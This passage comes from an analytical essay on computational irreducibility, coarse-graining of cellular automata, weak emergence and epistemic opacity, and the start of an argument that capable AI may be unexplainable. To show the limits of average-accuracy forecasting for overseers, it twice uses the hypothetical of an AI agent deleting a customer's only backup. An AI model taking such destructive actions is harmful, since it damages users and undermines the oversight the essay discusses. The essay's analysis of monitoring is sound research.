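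One of their examples can be worked by hand. Rule 146 makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. The patterns it produces look random, and the rule may well be irreducible. The coarse version groups the cells into blocks of three and makes a coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block are black.

Three adjacent black cells depend on five cells in the row above, labelled a to e. The patterns abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001.

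- If abc is 100, then b and c are white, so bcd has to be 001 and d is black. But then cde begins with 01, and neither pattern that begins with 01 gives a black cell.
- If abc is 001, then bcd begins with 01, which fails for the same reason.
- If abc is 111, then bcd begins with 11 and has to be 111, and the same goes for cde.

So three adjacent black cells can only come from five, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells always produce seven, then five, then three. A block is all black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on both sides of it are all black now. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

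Rule 128 has a shortcut because a cell is black after t steps exactly when the 2t + 1 starting cells centred on it are all black. To find out whether a certain block in rule 146 will be all black after three million steps, one can check the 6,000,003 starting cells centred on it and stop at the first white one.

This prediction is exact and works for every starting row, but for most rows it gives little information. If fair coin tosses set the starting row, the chance that a given block is all black after 30 steps is 2⁻⁶³. Any given block in the coarse picture is therefore almost certainly blank by then, while rule 146 keeps producing a disorderly pattern in the underlying cells.

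### How many rules have a coarse description

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not count projections that give every block the same value, since these always satisfy the condition and describe nothing. The 16 rules for which they found none were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. Rule 30, the usual example of a process with no known shortcut, also has no known coarse-graining of this kind.

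With two colours of coarse cell, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 projections to try for blocks of N cells, which is 14 for blocks of two and 65,534 for blocks of four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, estimated that trying all of them for blocks of seven would take about 10²⁷ years. Their algorithm rejects a projection as soon as part of it violates the condition, which let a laptop finish the search for blocks of seven. It found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the 16 rules. Song and Grochow know of no method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

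Coarse-graining can discard detail that has no lasting effect. If two different blocks soon lead to the same future, treating them as one loses nothing in the long run. Under rule 110, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of twelve cells are redundant in this way. Removing them shortens the list of blocks, but the remaining description is as complex as rule 110 itself.

A coarse-graining that turns a complex rule into a simple one has to discard detail that affects the future. In rule 146, for example, replacing one block that is not all black with another such block can change the pattern over a region that keeps growing, but it never affects the coarse cells.

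Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified other complex rules besides rule 146. They reduced rules 18, 54, 110 and 126 to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. They describe rule 110 as the only elementary rule proved to be irreducible, because it is universal. But they treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, and Zwirn considers the irreducibility of rule 110 unproved under his stricter definition. Their general point does not depend on rule 110. Any irreducible automaton can be extended by giving each cell a second value that follows rule 128 independently of the first. The combined automaton is as hard to predict in full as the original, but ignoring the first value leaves only rule 128.

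Such a construction is artificial, and the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 isn't much more informative. The reduction works because rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010. The projection makes a coarse cell black if its block is 01010 and white otherwise, so every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step. Song and Grochow explain that reducing a rule to rule 0 always amounts to finding a block that never occurs. Of their 56 new coarse-grainings, 32 lead to rule 0 or its counterpart, rule 255, which turns every cell black.

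In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that the rule 110 example may seem trivial and offer another, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik had left some entries in its table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour, they could coarse-grain the automaton to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The four-colour automaton shows where three kinds of lasting structure are and leaves out everything else that happens.

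Rule 184 has a more useful coarse description. It models a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. If one groups the cells in pairs and records only the number of cars in each pair, these counts follow an exact rule. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* shows that the result is a map of empty road, moving traffic and jams, with a slight distortion at the edges of the jams. A traffic planner would want roughly this map. However, rule 184 is not one of the hard rules.

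Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the 16 rules they had not managed to coarse-grain could also be coarse-grained with larger blocks. The table that updates a block of N cells becomes enormous as N grows, but a short program can always compute it from the eight entries of the original rule. The table's Kolmogorov complexity therefore becomes tiny relative to its size, and they conjectured that such an orderly table nearly always allows a coarse-graining. They tested 10,000 automata for each combination of block size and number of colours. As the blocks grew, the share of automata with at least one block that never occurs approached 100%, and every such automaton can be coarse-grained to rule 0.

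This experiment gives no reason to expect success with the 16 rules. Every block of cells can occur under rule 30, so no block size will reduce it to rule 0. The same is true of rules 45, 106 and 154, because changing one particular outer cell of the pattern always changes the result. A coarse-graining of these rules would have to be more informative. Israeli and Goldenfeld ran another experiment with projections that send equally many values to black and white, and it too succeeded more often when the table was simple. But they used randomly generated tables, not the tables for blocks of actual rules.

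### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

Coarse-graining can make some properties of a system easier to predict, but not others. Some writers go too far and take it to show that irreducibility is only a matter of perspective. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. The molecules move chaotically, but the pressure p, volume V and temperature T obey the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The paper concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. The gas law gives the pressure on the walls, but it doesn't reduce the work of predicting where a particular molecule will be in an hour.

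The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, defends a more careful claim, that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. To call a process irreducible may mean that the halting problem applies to it, that no algorithm with a lower time complexity gives its outcome, or that predicting it is NP-hard.
2. If the halting problem applies to a process, this excludes only a single algorithm that predicts the outcome in all cases.
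3. If no algorithm has a lower time complexity, this excludes faster prediction only as the length of the run grows without limit.
4. If predicting a process is NP-hard, this excludes only exact predictions.
5. Whichever meaning one chooses, coarse-graining can remove the irreducibility, so it applies only to predictions with full precision.
6. Scientific predictions never cover all cases, unlimited time or full precision, and scientists still call many of the things they study predictable.
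7. Therefore a process can be irreducible and still be predictable in the sense that matters in science.

The second step follows from the definition of the halting problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi believes this reading of irreducibility is the closest to Wolfram's texts. This is debatable, because Wolfram usually writes about the work needed to reach a given step of a computation.

For the third step, he compares algorithms that compute the number of bacteria after n generations, starting from one. Algorithm A goes through the bacteria in every generation and adds one for each, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, so it takes n doublings. Algorithm B′ also works generation by generation but performs more operations in each. B and B′ have the same time complexity, because constant factors do not count, yet someone who runs B will know the outcome of B′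 before B′ has finished. Over a few generations, even A is faster than B′. If B′ needs 100 operations per generation, it needs 900 for nine generations, while A needs 511. At ten generations B′ becomes faster, with 1,000 operations to A's 1,023.

A process with the best possible time complexity may still be slower than another method over any run people care about. But B computes the total for every generation, just as B′ does, and Zwirn and Delahaye would count the two as following the same path. Running B simulates B′ faster but doesn't avoid simulating it. This is enough for Ghomi because he understands prediction as describing something before observing it, which a fast simulation makes possible. It doesn't refute someone who claims only that simulation is necessary.

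The fourth step concerns NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. No known method solves every case of any of them in polynomial time. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that this would take 10⁶² centuries for 100 towns, even if every atom in the universe were a processor. He replies that good approximate answers are often easy to find.

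The estimate assumes a search through every possible route. With programs that rule out most routes without examining them, mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of towns. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so many individual cases may be easy to solve exactly. This supports Ghomi's conclusion more strongly than his own example does. But approximation is not always easier. If the distances between towns can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest one, unless P equals NP.

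The sixth step is that prediction comes in degrees. Weather forecasters measure their success with the Brier score, which compares the probability given to each outcome with what happened. For n forecasts with r possible outcomes each, the score is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gave to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines four forecasters who each make predictions for ten days, all of which turn out to be rainy.

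| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 100% rain on all ten days | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% rain on six days, 60% sun on four | 0.48 |
| Bold | 90% rain on six days, 90% sun on four | 0.66 |
| Demon | 100% sun on all ten days | 2 |

Cautious gets 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 on each of the six good days and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 on each of the four bad ones, for an average of 0.48. Bold favours the right outcome on the same days but scores worse for being too confident. Someone who gave rain a 50% chance every day would score 0.5, which is only slightly worse than Cautious and better than Bold.

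Real predictions fall between the extremes because instruments have limited precision, computers store a limited number of digits, and small errors grow until a long-range forecast is useless. If only perfect predictions counted, nothing in nature would be predictable, which is why Ghomi thinks that irreducibility can't serve the purpose for which some philosophers of emergence use it.

His conclusion that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability seems right, but it doesn't provide a method for predicting a particular process. In the centre column of rule 30, for instance, a forecaster who gives every cell a 50% chance of being black scores 0.5, and nobody knows a quick method that does better for distant cells. The number of black cells has been much easier to predict. For the first billion cells, a guess of half would have been off by about 0.005%.

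Cryptographers build functions for which rough prediction seems to be as hard as exact prediction. A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits that looks random and changes completely if one letter of the text changes. If someone applies a good hash function a million times, feeding each output back in, nobody knows how to guess even one bit of the result better than a coin toss without doing nearly all of the steps. Such functions are consistent with Ghomi's argument, because the scrambling and the lack of a shortcut together prevent rough prediction. But they show that a forecaster can't count on finding an approximate answer.

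### What has to survive the loss of detail

An exact coarse-graining may be less useful than one that makes mistakes. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, dropped the requirement that the coarse rule be right for every starting row. With blocks of two, the exact coarse-graining of rule 186 leads to rule 128 and captures only triangles that soon disappear. Their inexact one captures the diagonal stripes that persist. It leads to rule 170, which shifts the whole row one cell left at every step. Rule 186 gives each cell the colour of its right-hand neighbour except when the pattern is 100, so it agrees with rule 170 once no two adjacent cells are white.

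Weeks and colleagues compare coarse descriptions using mutual information, the amount by which knowing the coarse state reduces uncertainty about the detailed state. They calculate it as H(S) + H(L) − H(S, L), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the coarse state, H(L) is the uncertainty about the detailed state, and H(S, L) is the uncertainty about both together. This measure helps separate informative coarse-grainings from empty ones such as the reductions to rule 0. But it treats all information alike, while the person asking for a prediction may care about only one event.

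A forecaster can score almost perfectly on average and still miss a rare, harmful action, which is a serious limitation for an overseer. Suppose an AI agent does the same kind of job 1,000 times and once deletes a customer's only backup. A forecaster who gives this event no chance in any run has a Brier score of 0.002, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst. Another forecaster picks out two suspicious runs, including the harmful one, and gives the event a 50% chance in each and no chance in the rest. Her score is 0.001. The two scores are nearly the same, but only the second forecaster gives the overseer a chance to prevent the damage. Estimating how often a neural network will do something this rare is itself difficult.

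Ghomi's argument therefore helps someone predict a quantity Q only if Q can still be determined after detail is lost. In an exact coarse-graining, the coarse state determines Q if any two detailed states that look the same after grouping have the same value of Q. The coarse cells must also follow a rule of their own, and someone must be able to get that rule's results with substantially less work. Having fewer cells to update helps only to a limited extent. With blocks of two, the coarse automaton needs a quarter of the updates, however long the run is. If the coarse description is only approximate, the coarse state may not always determine Q. Its usefulness then depends on how often it gets Q wrong and how much harm results, rather than on its average accuracy.

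Whether a coarse-graining meets this condition can depend on what the overseer needs to predict. Suppose an overseer of rule 146 needs advance warning of any run of five or more black cells. Every such run contains a complete block of three, wherever the block boundaries fall, so the reduction to rule 128 will never miss one. If the overseer instead needs warning of a single black cell between two white ones, the same coarse-graining is useless, because the block containing that cell is white in the coarse picture whether or not the cell is black.

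The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 is nearly worthless as a description of what rule 110 does. But if 01010 happened to be the dangerous pattern, the reduction would give the overseer a guarantee that the pattern can never appear after the starting row, whatever the starting row is and however long the automaton runs. The overseer can establish this by checking the 128 possible patterns of seven cells, without running the automaton any further.

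An overseer cannot always choose the most convenient coarse description. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* concludes that the choice is partly subjective and partly dictated by the system, since each rule allows only certain projections and the observer has to choose among those. For the 16 resistant rules, no such projections are known. If a system does have coarse descriptions, the overseer still has to find one that keeps the dangerous event visible, and the search may take a lot of computation.

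## Explaining and understanding what must be simulated

Scientists often simulate a system because they have no other way to find out what it will do. When the run ends, they know the outcome but may be unable to explain it. Philosophers discuss how a system's behaviour relates to that of its parts under the name of emergence, and what a person can know and understand about a computation under the name of opacity.

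### Weak emergence

Philosophers call a property of a whole system emergent if it depends on the system's parts but is in some way independent of them. These two conditions seem to conflict. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, tries to remove the conflict by defining the independence precisely. On his account, the parts and their interactions fix everything the whole does, but in some systems the only way to derive the whole's behavior is to work through those interactions step by step.

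Bedau's definition applies to systems whose large-scale objects consist entirely of small-scale parts, each of which changes by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and its neighbours'. The micro facts are the rule, the state and position of every part, anything that enters from outside, and any chance events. A property is weakly emergent if and only if simulation is the only way to derive it from the micro facts. Bedau equates weak emergence with computational irreducibility. He contrasts it with strong emergence, in which the whole would have causal powers that no knowledge of the parts could explain. He sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in science, though he leaves open whether consciousness might be an example.

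He illustrates the definition with five two-dimensional cellular automata, in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours.

| Automaton | A dead cell comes alive if it has | A live cell survives if it has | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | any number of live neighbours | any number of live neighbours | Every cell is alive after one step |
| Spreading Life | at least one live neighbour | any number of live neighbours | One live cell becomes a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps |
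| Game of Life | exactly three | two or three | Some patterns die out or settle down, others grow forever |
| 3-3 Life | exactly three | exactly three | Patterns soon shrink to a few small remnants |
| 2-2 Life | exactly two | exactly two | A disorderly mass of cells spreads without end |

Nobody needs to run All Life or Spreading Life to know what they will do. But Bedau maintains that the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, will grow forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into small patterns that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from six gliders that fly away forever. The end of its growth is therefore weakly emergent.

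The run alone doesn't prove that the growth has ended, because it covers only finitely many steps. Someone also has to recognise that each remaining pattern stays fixed or repeats, and that none of them will collide. So the derivation combines simulation with ordinary reasoning, which suggests measuring emergence by how much simulation a derivation needs. A glider on an empty grid needs only four steps, because it then returns to its original shape. The R pentomino needs 1,103 steps, and Langton's ant on a white grid needs about 10,000.

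How much must be simulated depends on what reasoning one allows. Without mathematical induction, for example, nobody could draw a conclusion about all later steps of a glider from its first four. Bedau accepts that properties range from less to more emergent. The numbers of simulated steps are also only upper limits, because a shorter derivation may exist. Bedau holds that a property with a shorter derivation is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found that derivation. No one has proved that the R pentomino lacks one.

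### What explains a stream of gliders

Bedau thinks that when an outcome can be derived only by simulation, the history of all the parts is sometimes its only explanation. He imagines a disorderly pattern in the Game of Life that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. Nothing explains these gliders except the histories of the individual cells.

Now suppose that the six gliders come from a glider gun, a pattern that sends out a new glider every 46 steps. The histories of the cells still account for every glider, but they leave out that the same stream would have come from different cells, as long as they formed the same kind of gun. Bedau gives a similar explanation of a traffic jam during a transit strike. You could trace how each car got stuck behind another, but everyone would have been late even with different cars on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic above a critical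 density. He concludes that such large-scale explanations describe a real structure in the world and are more than a convenience for people who can't follow the details.

The example of the gun is weaker than it looks. Explaining the stream by saying that any gun would have produced it is almost circular, since a pattern counts as a gun because it produces such streams. One could equally say that the disorderly pattern would always send out its six gliders.

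But the gun repeats, so someone who has followed it for 46 steps can work out when the thousandth glider will leave, provided nothing disturbs the gun. On a strict reading of Bedau's definition, the thousandth glider is hardly emergent. The large-scale explanation works well here because the process has a shortcut, just as traffic density is useful because it lets people predict a jam without following each car.

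Bedau explains growth in 2-2 Life without such a shortcut. He started the automaton from two patterns of 30 live cells that differed only in the position of one cell. After 50 steps, the two masses differed in detail but looked much the same. He explains their growth by a general law, learned from watching 2-2 Life run, that nearly every starting pattern grows without end. People can use the law to predict growth, but it doesn't explain why 2-2 Life grows and 3-3 Life does not.

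### Emergence as a property of processes

Huneman (2008) argues in *Emergence Made Ontological?* that the problem with comparing the properties of wholes with those of their parts is that almost every property of a whole then counts as emergent. The philosopher William Wimsatt, for example, listed conditions that a property must meet to be a mere sum of the parts, such as staying the same when parts change places. Huneman objects that almost nothing except mass meets them all. He proposes that emergence belongs primarily to processes rather than properties, and he counts a process as emergent if no method reaches its final state faster than simulation.

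The same pattern can then result from an emergent process or an ordinary one. When alternating black and white cells in a row all change colour at every step, the process is ordinary, because one can find the row's state after n steps by checking whether n is odd or even. Huneman notes that an identical blinking pattern appears in a model of how neighbours come to share local customs, and he counts that process as emergent.

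Huneman also answers an objection by Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies. Epstein argues that a full description of a bee includes how it interacts with other bees, so a collection of fully described bees will generate the hive. On his view, nothing in such a model is emergent if the word means that the hive does not follow from the bees, and everything is if it means that the bees generate the hive. Huneman replies that people can deduce the hive in two ways. They can always let each bee follow its rules and see what results. In some models, they can also go from an early state of the whole to the final one without the steps in between. Huneman calls a model emergent if this second way is not possible.

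To show that this difference does not depend on human abilities, Huneman uses a theorem by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. The theorem concerns many identical machines, each in one of k possible states. At every step, a central control counts the machines in each state and sends all of them the same signal, 0 or 1. Each machine then moves to a new state that depends on its current state and the signal.

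Suppose the control treats all states alike, for instance by sending 0 if every state contains equally many machines and 1 otherwise. Machines in the same state move together as a crowd. The crowd sizes, and therefore the signal, can change only when crowds merge. This can happen at most k − 1 times, and between mergers the machines repeat the same moves, so it is easy to skip ahead without simulating each step.

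If the control instead compares particular states, such as by checking whether state 1 contains more machines than state 2, the signal can keep changing. Predicting the system at time T is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

Huneman concludes that the difference between the two cases would remain even for someone with infinite cognitive abilities. The theorem supports him, but less firmly than he suggests. It rules out a fast method only if PSPACE contains problems that are not in P, which nobody had proved when he wrote. He also treats PSPACE as known to be larger than NP (the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time), but this was an open question too. The theorem also measures difficulty by the number of digits in T, so it is consistent with a method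 that takes √T steps, which would still be much faster than simulation.

### A fact about nature or about us

Bedau denies that weak emergence reflects a human limitation. He imagines a supercalculator many orders of magnitude faster than any person. Its answers might seem instantaneous, but it would still have to go through every step. The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that this doesn't make weak emergence a feature of the world in the sense Bedau wants. If large-scale facts are nothing over and above small-scale facts, she argues, then whether someone can derive the large-scale facts without simulation is only a question about knowledge.

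In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain replies that a limit on every possible knower suggests that some feature of the world causes it. Georg Cantor proved that nobody, however clever, can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers. Similarly, an irrational number is one that nobody can write as a ratio of whole numbers, but this is a fact about the number.

Her comparison works only where someone has proved that no shortcut exists. Cantor had a proof, but in most examples of weak emergence people have only failed to find a shortcut. Even with a proof, Wilson could accept that how much work it takes to derive an outcome is an objective fact about the process, and still deny that a glider is anything more than its cells. That denial seems right, because the number of steps in a derivation adds no new object or cause to the world.

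Berenstain also thinks Bedau's definition includes too much. Many disorderly states of the Game of Life can be derived only by simulation, but few people would call them emergent. She therefore requires the large-scale state to be compressible, meaning it has a description shorter than a list of all its cells. For example, listing the cells of a 12 by 12 grid takes 144 bits. If only 28 are black, there are fewer than 2⁹⁹ ways to place them, so fewer than 110 bits can give their number and arrangement. To make the requirement objective, she measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity.

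Disorderly states qualify again under this measure. The millionth row of rule 30 looks like noise, but it passes her test because its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, like that of the centre column. The test excludes only states whose disorder comes from a random starting state or from chance events during the run.

Huneman deals with disorder differently, using filters developed by James Crutchfield and his colleagues. These remove the regular background from a picture of an automaton so that the boundaries and moving particles stand out. A filter applied to rule 22 from a random start revealed no such structures, so Huneman would class the rule's states as random rather than as interesting emergent patterns. He admits that this method may not exclude every random pattern.

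### The dilemma about prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that prediction comes in degrees, which creates a dilemma for anyone who bases emergence on unpredictability. If only perfect predictions count, almost everything in nature is emergent, even the orbit of a single planet. If imperfect predictions also count, people can predict some irreducible processes, so irreducibility no longer guarantees emergence.

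Bedau can partly avoid the first half of the dilemma, because his definition assumes complete knowledge of the micro facts. A formula gives a planet's position at any later time from its exact current position and velocity, so its orbit is not weakly emergent. People can have this complete knowledge of a cellular automaton.

The second half affects Bedau more, but it doesn't refute his definition. Rule 128 predicts which blocks of three cells will be all black in rule 146, so this property is not weakly emergent, even if the full row is. Bedau's definition allows for this because it applies to one property at a time. But showing that a process is irreducible doesn't show that any particular large-scale property of it is emergent.

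Oddly, his definition also allows a property to be both weakly emergent and easy to predict. He classes endless growth in 2-2 Life as weakly emergent, although anyone who has watched a few runs will expect it. He accepts this because they expect it from experience rather than deriving it from the micro facts. The dilemma is more serious for philosophers who use "emergent" to mean surprising or unpredictable.

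### Opacity and its degrees

A weakly emergent process need not be mysterious to someone who can follow it. Bedau's supercalculator would know every step of the R pentomino's history. People usually can't follow the steps of a large simulation, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity for this situation. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, quotes two definitions that Humphreys gave in 2009:

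- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if that person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing how the result came about.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

A short program may be opaque to a student only until the student has worked through it. Humphreys, however, considers computer simulations essentially opaque to humans, because no one can examine and justify every step.

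San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists can reduce it. His example is a pendulum of length L. If θ is its angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its motion follows the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this as a problem for a computer, which works out the motion in many small steps. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and replacing one with the other gives a simple solution. A pendulum released from the angle θ₀ then has the angle

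θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t).

Anyone who knows some calculus can follow the derivation of this formula, so San Pedro counts the formula as completely transparent. One might object that someone who uses the formula has stopped simulating. San Pedro answers that simulation, in a broad sense, includes choosing and simplifying the model. He also considers that expert knowledge of this kind may only move the opacity somewhere else.

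The example does not show that people can make an irreducible process transparent, because the pendulum already had a shortcut. Mathematicians have long had an exact solution, even for large swings, in terms of elliptic functions. The simpler formula also describes a slightly different motion. A pendulum released from 20 degrees takes about 0.8% longer per swing than the formula predicts, so after about 65 full swings the formula puts it on the opposite side from where it really is. San Pedro's scientists gain transparency by giving up accuracy, which may or may not be acceptable for their purpose.

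### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition is unclear about what the relevant elements of a process are. If the elements are large, such as the whole system's computed state at a given time, a scientist may be able to know them all. If they are as small as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid this difficulty by treating a simulation as an argument from its assumptions to its result. In Beisbart's summary, they call a simulation opaque if nobody can check by hand that the argument is correct.

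They took this idea from a debate about mathematical proof. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of more than a thousand. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement is reducible, which means that a smallest five-colour map can't contain it. If it did, the map could be replaced by a smaller one, and a four-colouring of the smaller map would yield one of the original. A smallest five-colour map therefore can't exist, so no map needs five colours.

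Nobody could check all the arrangements by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can check it by hand, and concluded that the four-colour proof is not. Paul Teller disagreed, arguing that Appel and Haken did survey all the cases, with the help of a computer. Their disagreement is partly about whether a mathematician with a computer counts as a single investigator. Many mathematicians complain instead that the proof goes through a long list of cases without showing why four colours are always enough.

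Beisbart similarly objects to defining opacity as a lack of surveyability. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation, so the simulation is perfectly surveyable for her. She can still know that the result is correct without understanding why it came about. She may not see how the steps are connected, for example that a variable is above 1 because two others passed certain values a step earlier. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

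### Understanding why an outcome came about

Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult for average scientists to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with HadCM3, a British Met Office climate model that predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100.

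There are three kinds of explanation for this number:

- A physical explanation describes the currents in the computer's circuits.
- A computational explanation goes through the calculations.
- A representational explanation refers to the climate described by the model, its starting state and the laws that it follows.

Physical and computational explanations are far too long for anyone to know. A representational explanation is fairly easy to know, because the scientists put the starting state and the laws into the model and can test whether the program solves the equations correctly. They therefore know why the model gave 0.44 metres, in the sense that these laws and this starting state lead to that result.

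Understanding requires more. Beisbart adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands an outcome can also draw conclusions about similar cases. A scientist who fully understood the number could say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which changes would produce a rise of 0.32 metres instead. Scientists find this very difficult with a model as complicated as HadCM3.

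Climate scientists can and do rerun the model with different clouds. But Beisbart argues that a method remains opaque if each answer takes a great deal of computing time. In 2011, one processor needed about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that speed, a run from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Repeated runs can give scientists a feel for how the model behaves, but usually only for the direction of a change, not its size.

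His reply makes understanding depend on the speed of computers. This may seem strange, because if the model ran in a second, a scientist could answer questions about other clouds almost at once without having any more insight into why clouds behave as they do. Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean for a person and a computer working together as one investigator.

Humphreys and Beisbart both refer to people's abilities in their definitions of opacity. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) claims that some opacity in computer simulations and machine learning does not stem from any agent's limits and would remain if those limits were removed. Bedau's disorderly pattern with its six gliders may be an example. If only the histories of the cells explain the gliders, no investigator, however capable, can find a more general explanation. But a being that could take in all those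 histories at once might not feel that anything was missing. Whether the process is opaque to this being depends on whether understanding requires a general explanation or only a complete one.

### Three levels of understanding, applied to rule 30

Susan's case suggests separating three things people mean by understanding a process: knowing the rule, following every step, and grasping why the outcome happened.

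Anyone can learn rule 30 by memorising its eight entries. Near the top of the pattern, it is also easy to follow every step. The centre cell on row 5 is black because the three cells above it are 011. Those three cells come from the patterns 110, 100 and 001 on row 3, which can be traced back to the single black cell on row 1. Tracing the centre cell on row 1,000,000 in the same way would take a person about 16,000 years at one cell per second.

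Someone who understands why a cell has its colour should be able to tell, without running the rule again, how the colour would change if the starting row were different. This is easy for rule 90. After a million steps, each cell depends on 128 starting cells, and changing any one of them flips the cell's colour. For rule 30, nobody knows a general way to answer such questions without running it again.

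But people can answer some of them. The table for rule 30 shows that changing only the left cell of a pattern always changes the new cell. A change in the starting cell a million places to the left of the centre can reach the centre within a million steps only by moving one place to the right at every step. At each step along this path, it therefore changes only the left cell of a pattern, which reverses the new cell. So people can be certain that the centre cell after a million steps would have had the opposite colour if that starting cell had been black instead of white, even if they don't know the centre cell's actual colour.

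Some large-scale features of rule 30 are just as easy to grasp. For example, the right-hand edge of its central triangle is black all the way down because the pattern 100 always produces a black cell. People can understand parts of a process that seems irreducible, even though nobody can explain the centre column except by going through its history.

### Neural networks

With a neural network, even knowing the rule may tell a person very little. A tiny network can carry out one step of rule 90. If a and b are the two neighbours of a cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the network computes

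h₁ = max(a + b, 0), h₂ = max(a + b − 1, 0), new cell = h₁ − 2h₂.

Here h₁ is the number of black neighbours, and h₂ is 1 only if both are black. The result is 1 when exactly one neighbour is black, as rule 90 requires. A person can say what each part of this network does. In large networks, though, developers set the weights with an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the errors on a set of examples. Nobody assigns a meaning to any particular weight, and working one out afterwards can be very difficult.

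HadCM3's representational explanation is easy to know because scientists built the model from quantities such as temperature and pressure. A trained network usually comes with no such explanation. Its developers can describe the calculation and what the input and output mean, but they have no description of what the steps in between represent.

People can fail to understand a network in two ways. They may not see how its training and weights lead to a certain output, or they may not know which features of the data the output depends on. They can solve one problem without necessarily solving the other. A network called SPINN helped astronomers discover four pulsars, which are rotating stars that emit regular pulses. Someone could follow every multiplication in such a network and still not know which features of those signals led it to pick them out. An astronomer could also alter parts of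 a signal to find out which ones matter, without learning how the network processes them.

This kind of opacity does not come from irreducibility. A single forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and a computer can finish it quickly. A shortcut that gave the same output with less work wouldn't show what the network has learned. Irreducibility may add a separate difficulty when an AI agent makes thousands of passes, each depending on the ones before it.

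The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that whether scientists can learn about the world through a network often depends less on its opacity than on whether they have evidence linking it to the thing they want to understand. Doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations. A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces does not explain anything about orientation, because there is no comparable evidence about what connects faces and orientation.

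Sullivan discusses scientists who want to understand something outside the network, such as a disease. An overseer often needs to understand the network's own behaviour, for instance why an AI agent deleted a customer's backup. Evidence about the outside world can't explain that. The overseer would need to know which change to the agent's instructions or files would have led it to leave the backup alone. Rerunning the agent with one change may show whether that change would have done so, but testing each further change requires another run.

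## The argument that capable AI must be unexplainable

Several writers claim that an AI system capable enough to be useful must remain beyond explanation. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has yet worked out what a neural network's weights do. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), bases the stronger claim on computational irreducibility.

### Wolfram's argument

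His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training a network means searching for weights that give the right results, and nothing in the search favours weights that people can understand.
2. Powerful systems make the richest use of computation, and this includes irreducible computation.
3. People can trace an irreducible computation step by step, but they cannot give a compact account of why it produces its result.
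4. So people cannot give such an account of a powerful trained system.
5. If developers allowed only systems that people can understand, training could not use irreducible computation.
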